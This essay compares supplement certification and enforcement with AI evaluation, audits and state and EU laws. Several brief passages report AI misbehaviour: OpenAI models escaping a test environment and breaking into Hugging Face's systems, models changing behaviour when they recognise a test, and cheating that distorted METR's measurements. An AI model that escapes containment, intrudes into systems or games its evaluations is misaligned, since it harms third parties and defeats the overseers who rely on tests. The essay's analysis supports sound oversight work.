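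California has already made audits compulsory in one such area, companion chatbots, where children are in no position to ask the company for an audit report. SB 1119 requires operators to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law with these requirements for such chatbots.

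## Who acts when a product or a seal is false

California's child safety audits, like every other rule on testing, depend on someone enforcing them. A false claim hurts the seller only if somebody discovers it, can prove it, and has the power to punish the seller or take the product off the market. In the United States, the FDA enforces the rules on what is in a supplement and how factories make it, while the FTC polices advertising for both supplements and AI. State attorneys general can also sue. Several states have recently written their own laws for the most advanced AI models.

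### From an inspection to a warning letter

The FDA inspected 800 supplement factories between October 2024 and September 2025. ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), based on records from a freedom-of-information request, reports that 49.1% of them received a Form 483, an inspector's list of apparent violations. The share was 47.6% for the 720 American factories and 72.5% for the 80 abroad. All ten factories inspected in India received the form.

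The American share fell from 61.5% in 2015 to 52% in 2020. Factories may be improving, or the drop may reflect which ones the FDA visited, since it inspects a different selection each time and reaches only a small fraction of all factories.

A factory can receive a Form 483 without having made bad pills. In 2020, the typical factory that received one had four violations, and one of the most common was having no specifications for the finished product's identity, purity or strength. A factory without those specifications might make good magnesium tablets, but it has no standard for rejecting a bad batch.

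A company can respond to a Form 483, and if its response is inadequate, the FDA may send a public warning letter. Citeline's *Dietary Supplement Sector Warnings Jump With FDA 'Program Alignment'* counted 81 warning letters to supplement companies in about a year, around 2017, an increase of more than 30. The FDA had begun to send inspectors who knew the supplement rules better. ConsumerLab's figures imply about 390 Form 483s in 2025. The years differ, and some letters concern marketing rather than factories, but most cited factories seem never to get a warning letter.

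In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company to fix the problem and warns that it may go to court to seize products or stop production. The letter carries no fine, so a company that responds quickly may pay only for the corrections.

The FDA is unlikely to inspect many more factories soon. NutraIngredients-USA's *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025) quotes an official as saying that people in the industry understand yearly inspections are capped. Most inspections are routine, and far fewer follow a bad test result or a report of harm. In 2025 a leaked government memo indicated that the FDA planned to outsource routine inspections of food factories, including those that make supplements.

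### Recalled supplements that were still on sale

If a supplement contains a hidden drug, the usual remedy is a recall. Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order one when a product is likely to cause serious harm, but companies nearly always recall products voluntarily, often at the agency's request.

Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested how well this works in *Presence of Banned Drugs in Dietary Supplements Following FDA Recalls* (2014). In the summer of 2013, they searched the websites of manufacturers and retailers for supplements that had been recalled between 2009 and 2012 because they contained drugs. The name, manufacturer and distributor all had to match those of the recalled product, according to Nutraceuticals World (2014). They analysed 27 products, bought an average of 34 months after the recall.

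Eighteen of the 27 still contained a drug, and 17 contained the same one the FDA had found. Long (2014), in *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*, gives the results by type:

| Type of supplement | Products tested | Still adulterated |
|---|---|---|
| Sports enhancement | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Weight loss | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| Sexual enhancement | 5 | 1 (20%) |

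A 2014 study in JAMA tested 27 recalled supplements that were still on sale and found that two-thirds of them still contained a drug. HealthDay's *Recalled Supplements Linger on U.S. Store Shelves* (2014) misreported this as two-thirds of recalled supplements still being on sale. The 27 came from a list of 274 recalled products. If none of the other 247 was both on sale and adulterated, about 7% of the full list was. The true rate is probably higher, since the researchers didn't count products sold under a new name. In *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014), the Council for Responsible Nutrition objected to how JAMA presented the results, but agreed that even one unsafe product is too many.

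Even at 7%, the study shows that a recall can fail long after the FDA has found and proved the problem. After nearly three years, some of these bottles were probably new stock, which would mean the makers had gone back to using the drug. The FDA could have found them as the researchers did, by ordering the products again.

### New York's DNA tests

Regulators also need a test that can prove what they allege. In February 2015, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, told GNC, Target, Walgreens and Walmart to stop selling certain store-brand herbal supplements. His office had commissioned DNA barcoding, which identifies a plant from short stretches of its DNA. Only 21% of the tests found DNA from the plant named on the label, according to *A.G. Schneiderman Asks Major Retailers To Halt Sales Of Certain Herbal Supplements*. Many found DNA from plants not listed on the label.

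DNA barcoding works well on a fresh leaf, but many herbal supplements are extracts. To make one, a factory soaks the plant in a solvent, filters the liquid and dries it, often with heat. This can destroy or remove the DNA while leaving the compounds that customers want, so a genuine ginkgo extract could fail the test. Barcoding can also detect a trace of rice powder, a common filler, without showing how much is there. Chemical methods, such as the chromatography that Cohen and Crawford used, test for the plant's compounds instead.

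The American Botanical Council, a nonprofit that promotes herbal medicine, objected to using DNA as the only test. NutraIngredients-USA's *ABC offers exhaustive look at history, implications of NYAG affair* (2015) called the method "thoroughly discredited". The council and the publication both depend on the herbal industry to some extent, but the chemistry supports their criticism. The 21% figure is poor evidence of how many of these products were fake, but it doesn't show that they were genuine. A chemical test of the same bottles could have shown which ones were.

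The case still changed what companies did. GNC reached an agreement with the attorney general in March 2015. Consumerist's *GNC Agrees To DNA, Allergen Testing Of Herbal Supplements* reports that GNC's products complied with federal rules, but that the company agreed to use DNA barcoding on its ingredients and to have suppliers test for common allergens. The manufacturer NBTY made a similar agreement in 2016. Its lawyer told USA Today that DNA tests could become another way to authenticate raw herbs (Fortune (2016)). This use is sensible because raw herbs still contain their DNA.

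A large retailer may well settle a weak case to end the bad publicity. An AI regulator could win a similar settlement with a case based on a poor benchmark, and the developer might agree to run that benchmark for years whether or not it measures anything useful.

### Certifiers that skipped the checks

The FTC can act against a false seal on any product because the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Its most detailed advice on seals is in the Green Guides, which cover environmental claims. The 2012 edition added a section on certifications and seals, Nutraceuticals World (2012) reports. Under the guides, a marketer should make clear what a seal is based on and disclose any important connection to the certifier. The marketer must still have evidence for its claims, even with a third-party certificate. The guides don't cover supplement seals or AI badges, but the FTC Act's ban on deception applies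 to both.

Tested Green sold environmental certificates from February 2009 to April 2010. It charged $189.95 a year for "Rapid" certification and $549.95 for "Pro", which supposedly required documents and possibly a site visit. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC* (2011), applicants only had to give a name and address and pay by credit card. All 129 people who paid received a certificate, but the company claimed to have issued more than 45,000. Its owner also owned the two associations that endorsed it.

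A seal that anyone can buy fails the Bayes condition. The FTC alleged that Tested Green had deceived people itself and had given its customers the means to deceive others. Under the second theory, certifiers are answerable for what shoppers infer from a seal on someone else's product.

The final order barred Tested Green and its owner from making misrepresentations when selling anything, but the FTC (2011) mentions no fine in its announcement. If each customer paid for one year, the company had taken in about $25,000 to $71,000.

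TRUSTe did have standards for its privacy seal, though Edelman had found that sites displaying it were less trustworthy than average. It also promised to recertify every member each year, but the FTC alleged in November 2014 that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let members keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. In a settlement that became final in March 2015, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and faced up to $16,000 for each later violation of the order.

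That payment comes to less than $200 for each missed recertification, while a member could pay TRUSTe as much as $7,999 a year. The order also specified no consequences for the companies that had displayed the seal without a yearly check, according to Inside Privacy.

The FTC's case was about checks that TRUSTe missed, and did not depend on whether its members were trustworthy. Missed checks are much easier to prove from a certifier's records. So a certifier can probably stay within the law with a very weak standard if it describes the standard honestly and does the checks it promises. Buyers can't rely on the FTC to remove seals that are merely uninformative.

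### Two false claims about AI accuracy

The FTC has used the same law against AI companies that exaggerated how well their products worked. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias", told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of their faces with software.

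IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results, which showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of IntelliVision's algorithms was among the 100 best on one important measure, how often the software fails to recognise that two photos show the same person. A customer could have checked the accuracy claim on NIST's website. But the FTC did not announce its complaint until December 2024, about six years after the advertising began.

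Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing found it was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance. The tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text.

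Both companies settled. IntelliVision may not advertise the accuracy or fairness of its software without competent and reliable testing, and Workado needs similar evidence for claims about its detectors. Workado's order lasts 20 years and also requires it to describe its evidence on its website, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC. The FTC's descriptions of the two orders mention no fine. Fines are not normal in a first case of ordinary deception because the FTC usually has to obtain an order before it can seek a penalty for breaking it. Hunton reports that IntelliVision could pay up to $51,744 for each violation of its order.

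The claim "98% accurate" is also much easier to disprove than "trusted AI" or "independently evaluated". A seller could try to avoid a case like Workado's by running better tests, or just by making vaguer claims.

### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

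The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also forbids two kinds of false or misleading statements, if they are material:

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make one about whether it follows its own framework.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

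Suppose an evaluator tells a large developer that its model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the developer writes that "outside experts found no significant biological risk". That would be a clear violation. If the evaluator had instead missed the danger and the developer had reasonably relied on the report, the exemption would probably apply. A sloppy evaluator could therefore be legally useful to a developer, so it matters who chooses the evaluator.

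The rule is also narrow. A catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If a developer lies about the accuracy of its medical chatbot, SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply, and a regulator would have to use ordinary consumer law.

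The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the final text, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but the section on fines covers only the large ones.

SB 53 does improve the chance of discovery. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so customers will see only an anonymised yearly summary.

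### New York's register and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rule on false statements is nearly identical to California's, but the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

The Act also creates a register. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, identify its major owners and name people the state can contact. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, while the FDA has no such list of supplements.

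The penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will run the register and can write further rules.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and has the same fines as New York's law. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, required from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements.

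The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It then publishes the redacted version with a summary and sends the same redacted version to the state. The developer has to keep the full text, but DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to read it. If a developer cut too much, the attorney general might have no easy way to tell. An overseer who could read the full report, as proposed for METR's redacted work, would fix this with little extra work.

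The law requires auditors to be competent and free of certain conflicts of interest. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law creates no licence or registry for auditors, and no board to discipline them for poor work. Accounting firms know how to audit a company's controls but have less experience with frontier models, while specialised evaluators know the models but have less experience auditing controls. The developer also chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat originally did, though the law bars the two from sharing a financial interest.

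A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It was still a discussion draft when DLA Piper described it in July 2026.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies on first-party checks for most "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that makes the system assesses it and declares that it meets the rules. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has to assess AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Notified bodies also have to assess some biometric systems, mainly when the maker has not fully followed official standards. National governments approve these bodies.

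The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The American state laws on frontier models grant no comparable powers.

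The fines are also much larger. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) contrasts New York's fines with the EU's maximum of 7% of global revenue. That rate applies only to practices the EU bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. For most other violations, including those by makers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

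### When the tester gets it wrong

If a seal is false, a regulator could pursue the seller, the certifier or both. The cases against Tested Green and TRUSTe show that American certifiers can be liable for deceiving the public about their own checks. An honest but careless tester is harder to hold responsible.

A customer who relied on the seal might sue for negligence. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed such a claim by a woman who had slipped in new shoes advertised with the Good Housekeeping seal. The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit owes buyers reasonable care. But a buyer has to show that the tester was careless, that they relied on the seal and that the defect harmed them. Showing all this is feasible after a fall in slippery shoes, but very hard when the defect is lead taken in small doses over years.

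AI evaluators are even less exposed to liability, because they usually publish findings with warnings and do not certify anything. That may be fair to a nonprofit that tests a model for free in less than a week. If evaluators faced large damages for every danger they missed, the careful ones might stop testing, and the rest might write reports too vague to be wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to hold testers liable for false statements about what they did, but not for missing a problem that a competent test could also miss.

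The EU treats notified bodies more strictly. They must carry liability insurance, and authorities can fine them or withdraw their approval. But in a 2017 case about a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU's highest court ruled that the notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants. It had to act if it saw evidence of a problem, and national courts would decide whether it owed damages. A notified body for AI could face similar disputes about how thoroughly it should have checked.

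### Where the powers are missing

The table compares what each set of rules provides. "None stated" means the law creates no specific power, though a state attorney general may have general powers.

| | Supplements, federal | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to register | Factories, but not products | No | Large developers | Large developers | Many high-risk systems; notification of models with systemic risk |
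| Duty to test | Yes, by the maker | Assess risks under its own framework | Assess risks under its own framework | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Yes, mostly by the maker |
| Power to inspect | FDA can enter factories | None stated | None stated | No explicit right to the full audit report | Yes, including tests of models |
| Power to withdraw | FDA can order some recalls | None stated | None stated | None stated | Yes |
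| Maximum fine | No general civil fine; courts can impose criminal ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global revenue for most violations; 7% for banned practices |
| Liability of the tester | General law only | General law only | General law only | Independence rules, but no licence to lose | Fines, loss of approval and compulsory insurance |

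The FDA can enter a factory and order a recall, but it has too few inspectors to visit most factories often. Frontier AI has so few large developers that state officials could watch all of them closely, but the new laws mostly limit officials to reading what the developers send. Illinois's audits will help uncover problems, although the auditor works for the developer, not the state.

### What a $1 million fine deters

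A seller considering a false claim might compare the profit with the expected penalty, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that someone will expose the claim, and a 40% chance that the attorney general will then win a case over it. The chance of a fine is 10%, so if the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. That is 0.02% of $500 million, the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large.

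If a false claim wins a developer a contract worth $2 million in profit, the fine alone would not deter the developer, even if detection were certain. California's fine is per violation, so 20 separate false statements might cost up to $20 million, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. A court could treat one claim on 20 web pages as a single violation.

A percentage fine grows with the company's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, and a 10% chance of it would mean an expected cost of $150 million. The American figure would still be $100,000. These figures assume the maximum fine, and regulators often settle for less.

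The calculation also omits costs that may be much larger than the fine. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $40 million in lost sales, and proof would lead to another $10 million in lawsuits. Customers can leave without waiting for a court to prove the lie, so the chance of losing those sales is 25%. The expected cost is $10 million from lost sales and $1 million from lawsuits. Including the fine, the total is $11.1 million, and the fine is less than 1% of that.

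New York's and Illinois's laws do not themselves allow private lawsuits, so customers would need another legal ground, such as breach of contract. A business with a signed promise about a model's performance has a much better case than a person who read an advertisement.

Lost sales also depend on customers hearing about the problem and being able to leave. A bank that has built its software around one model may stay because switching is expensive. A supplement maker with a damaged name can sell the same pills under a new one. Certifiers can survive a scandal too. TRUSTe stayed in business after its settlement and later renamed itself TrustArc.

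## Where the comparison between supplements and AI breaks down

Supplement makers and AI developers both sell to customers who may never find out what they bought, so lessons from one market look useful in the other. Written out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Buyers of supplements and buyers of AI cannot see some of the qualities they care about.
2. In both markets, sellers mostly choose whether to have their products tested.
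3. Marks therefore fail in the same ways in both markets.
4. The same remedies should therefore work in both.

The two premises are roughly true of AI. A company can try out a chatbot more thoroughly than a shopper can try out a vitamin, and some AI audits will soon be compulsory, but much about the models is still hidden from buyers and much of the testing is still voluntary. The inference that certification marks for AI can fail in the same ways as those for supplements also holds up well, because it doesn't require AI models to resemble pills. Any mark is uninformative if bad sellers hold it as often as good ones, and the best evidence that sellers sway the testers they pay comes from Indian factories.

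The last step is much weaker because there is little direct evidence that the remedies work even for supplements, and each one depends on conditions that may be missing in AI.

### Lead has a unit

NSF and Consumer Reports disagree about how much lead is acceptable, but two competent laboratories testing the same powder should find about the same amount. A buyer can then apply whichever limit seems right.

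Many AI hazards have no agreed unit. Even METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating.

Anthropic tried to set limits in advance through its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules for managing severe risks that defined capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that these thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not be sure whether they had crossed it.

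It is plausible that these thresholds are ambiguous, since METR and Anthropic later disagreed about one of them. But ambiguity also benefits a developer that wants to release its model, so someone other than the developer should have a say in the judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on written risk reports and their external review.

A pass-or-fail seal like USP's therefore doesn't work for hazards such as help with biological weapons. Governments and customers need a reasoned judgement instead. They have no simple number to check it against, so it matters more that whoever makes it is independent.

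### Harm to people who bought nothing

A contaminated pill mainly harms the person who swallows it, so buyers who learn about the contamination can protect themselves. A misused AI model can harm people other than its user. Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. Personalised pornographic deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls.

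A seal on an image generator could not have warned a woman whose face appears in such an image, because she did not choose the generator. The person who made the image may have chosen it for its weak safeguards, and an honest safety rating would have made it easier to find. Some bodybuilders may likewise want the steroid that a laboratory finds in a supplement, but they mostly endanger themselves.

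Well-meaning buyers also have too little reason to pay for other people's safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per customer, saves the customer $2 and saves strangers $50. It is worth having, but a fully informed customer who considers only their own costs would choose a cheaper model without it.

Better-informed buyers are not enough to address these hazards. Test results can still help, but mainly if they reach a regulator, court or insurer that can make the developer pay for harm to others.

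### Attackers learn

The amount of lead in a sealed jar of protein powder doesn't change after testing, but an AI model can become less safe without changing, because attackers learn more about it. Suppose expert testers spend 40 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards and fail. If someone posts a working prompt a month later, anyone can copy it, and the testers' report, though accurate when written, no longer describes how well the model is protected.

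Attackers can also sell what they know. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes underground marketplaces for ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for an attack. The model may also change its behaviour if it can recognise a test.

People who adulterate food adapt to the tests used to catch them, even though contaminants themselves don't. Brundage and colleagues describe the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which baby formula containing melamine put thousands of babies in hospital. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, and the usual protein test measured nitrogen, so adding melamine to watered-down milk made the protein content look normal. Chemists could respond by testing for melamine itself, whereas a developer that blocks one harmful prompt may leave many variations of it that still work.

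Yearly retests are therefore too slow to support a claim that a model resists attacks. CDEI found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a more detailed certificate may need to expire sooner. Developers can continue testing between formal evaluations by offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws.

### A few large developers

The FDA can visit only a small fraction of supplement factories each year. If there were ten frontier AI developers, inspectors could visit each one monthly with 120 visits a year. An AI inspection may take weeks, but inspecting every frontier developer is at least possible.

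Because there are so few frontier AI developers, each refusal to be tested is also more serious. A supplement maker that refuses testing usually has a tiny share of the market, while a single frontier developer may serve hundreds of millions of people. Having so few developers makes evaluators more dependent on each company's goodwill.

It is also harder to tell whether an AI mark works. Researchers could compare a hundred or more supplements with and without a seal, but there are only a few frontier developers. If four of six developers have a mark and one of those four has a serious accident, that is very weak evidence about whether the mark works. Buyers have to look at what the evaluator did and found at each company, because the mark has no useful track record.

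This applies only to the companies that train the most capable models. Thousands of smaller firms build products on those models, and that part of the market is much more like the supplement market. An audit of a frontier model can help all of these firms' customers, but it can't show whether each firm has set up its own product safely.

### Harm before anything is sold

An AI model can do damage before anyone buys it, whereas a bad batch of capsules harms no customers if it stays in the warehouse. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems after escaping from a test environment, and an evaluator who bought only OpenAI's public products would not have examined that environment.

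Brundage and colleagues expect public products to reveal less over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to selected customers. An evaluator with an ordinary account would not see those systems or versions.

The obvious alternative is to inspect the developer, but this would have to cover more than a supplement factory inspection, which is mainly about the safety of the pills sold. An AI inspector would also need to examine what the developer's models can do inside the company. Customers who disliked the findings could switch to another developer, but the company might still use the models itself.

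### Aviation, finance and penetration testing

One could argue that supplements are the wrong comparison, and that AI has more in common with aircraft, company accounts or the computer networks that penetration testers attack. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from all three.

| Field | What AI could borrow | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Examination of the whole system, including its operators; compulsory reports of accidents and major incidents | Regulators may spend years on one design |
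| Financial auditing | Access to confidential records; different methods for finding mistakes and fraud | Auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, while AI has few comparable standards |
| Penetration testing | Skilled attackers who look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones | If the testers fail, a better-funded attacker may still succeed |

Each of these fields is a better comparison than supplements for part of the problem. Penetration testing deals with attackers who adapt, financial auditing with secrets inside a company, and aviation with complex systems that can kill people who did not choose them. None is a guarantee, as Enron's collapse showed for auditing.

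Comparisons with aviation and financial auditing are less helpful for understanding a voluntary mark, because an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified airliner and a company listed on a stock exchange generally has to have an audit. Supplements are better for studying why a seller volunteers for a test, which test it picks and how customers interpret the seal. Aviation still has one lesson that supplements can't offer.

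### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the design in March 2017.

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. They stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to represent the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

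Supplements have no close equivalent to Boeing's representatives, who had to serve both Boeing and the FAA. Supplement makers employ their own chemists, and certifiers employ their own auditors. At Boeing, important information did not reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Four of the representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing was not required to disclose it.

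In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed. AI developers could face a similar temptation under the EU's Code of Practice, which lets them skip an outside test if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Someone other than the developer should check whether the models are similar enough.

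Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Even a compulsory, properly issued certificate can be unreliable if the certifier depends on the company to point out what matters. An AI evaluator that only reads a developer's risk report has the same weakness.

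It can still be reasonable for a regulator to delegate routine work to the company it oversees. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing some of these certificates, alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality from both, and gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026. Boeing knew about the comparison, so the results don't show how it would behave if it were watched less closely. But an AI evaluator could use the same method to check whether a developer's own tests find as many problems as outside tests do.

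Those certificates concern finished planes, not whether a new design is safe. For the design of the smaller MAX-7, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical areas. A similar division seems sensible for AI. Developers could run routine tests, subject to spot checks, while outsiders examine new and dangerous abilities themselves.

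AI evaluators can't copy the FAA's pace, because the Boeing 737 MAX 7 took almost a decade to approve and developers often replace a model within months. Developers have an advantage, though, when a problem turns up after release. The FAA's approval of the larger MAX 10 in October 2026 triggered new safety requirements across the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). An AI developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, although it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

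### The AI products most like supplements

The supplement comparison works best for narrow AI tools that do one measurable task, stay the same between updates and have failures that mainly harm their buyers. One example is software that copies amounts from printed invoices into a company's accounts. A tester could buy it anonymously, run it on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices and count the mistakes. If it got 12 wrong, the error rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. A certifier could set a limit of 3%, license a seal to tools that pass and retest them after each update.

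Transcription software has a measurable error rate, and when a company uses it for its own meetings, the mistakes mostly affect the buyer, as they do with supplements. Facial recognition and tools that detect AI-written text also have measurable error rates, but their mistakes can hurt people who didn't buy them, such as a shopper whom a camera wrongly identifies as a thief or a student whom a teacher wrongly accuses of cheating. The shop or the school could learn from a seal how accurate the tool is, but the shopper and the student would still need a way to challenge the result.

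General-purpose agents are much less like supplements, because customers can give them many tasks and permissions. Even the invoice reader becomes harder to certify if its buyer lets it make payments. Fraudsters would then have a reason to design invoices that fool it, so its 1.2% error rate on ordinary invoices would no longer be a good guide to how much money the buyer might lose.
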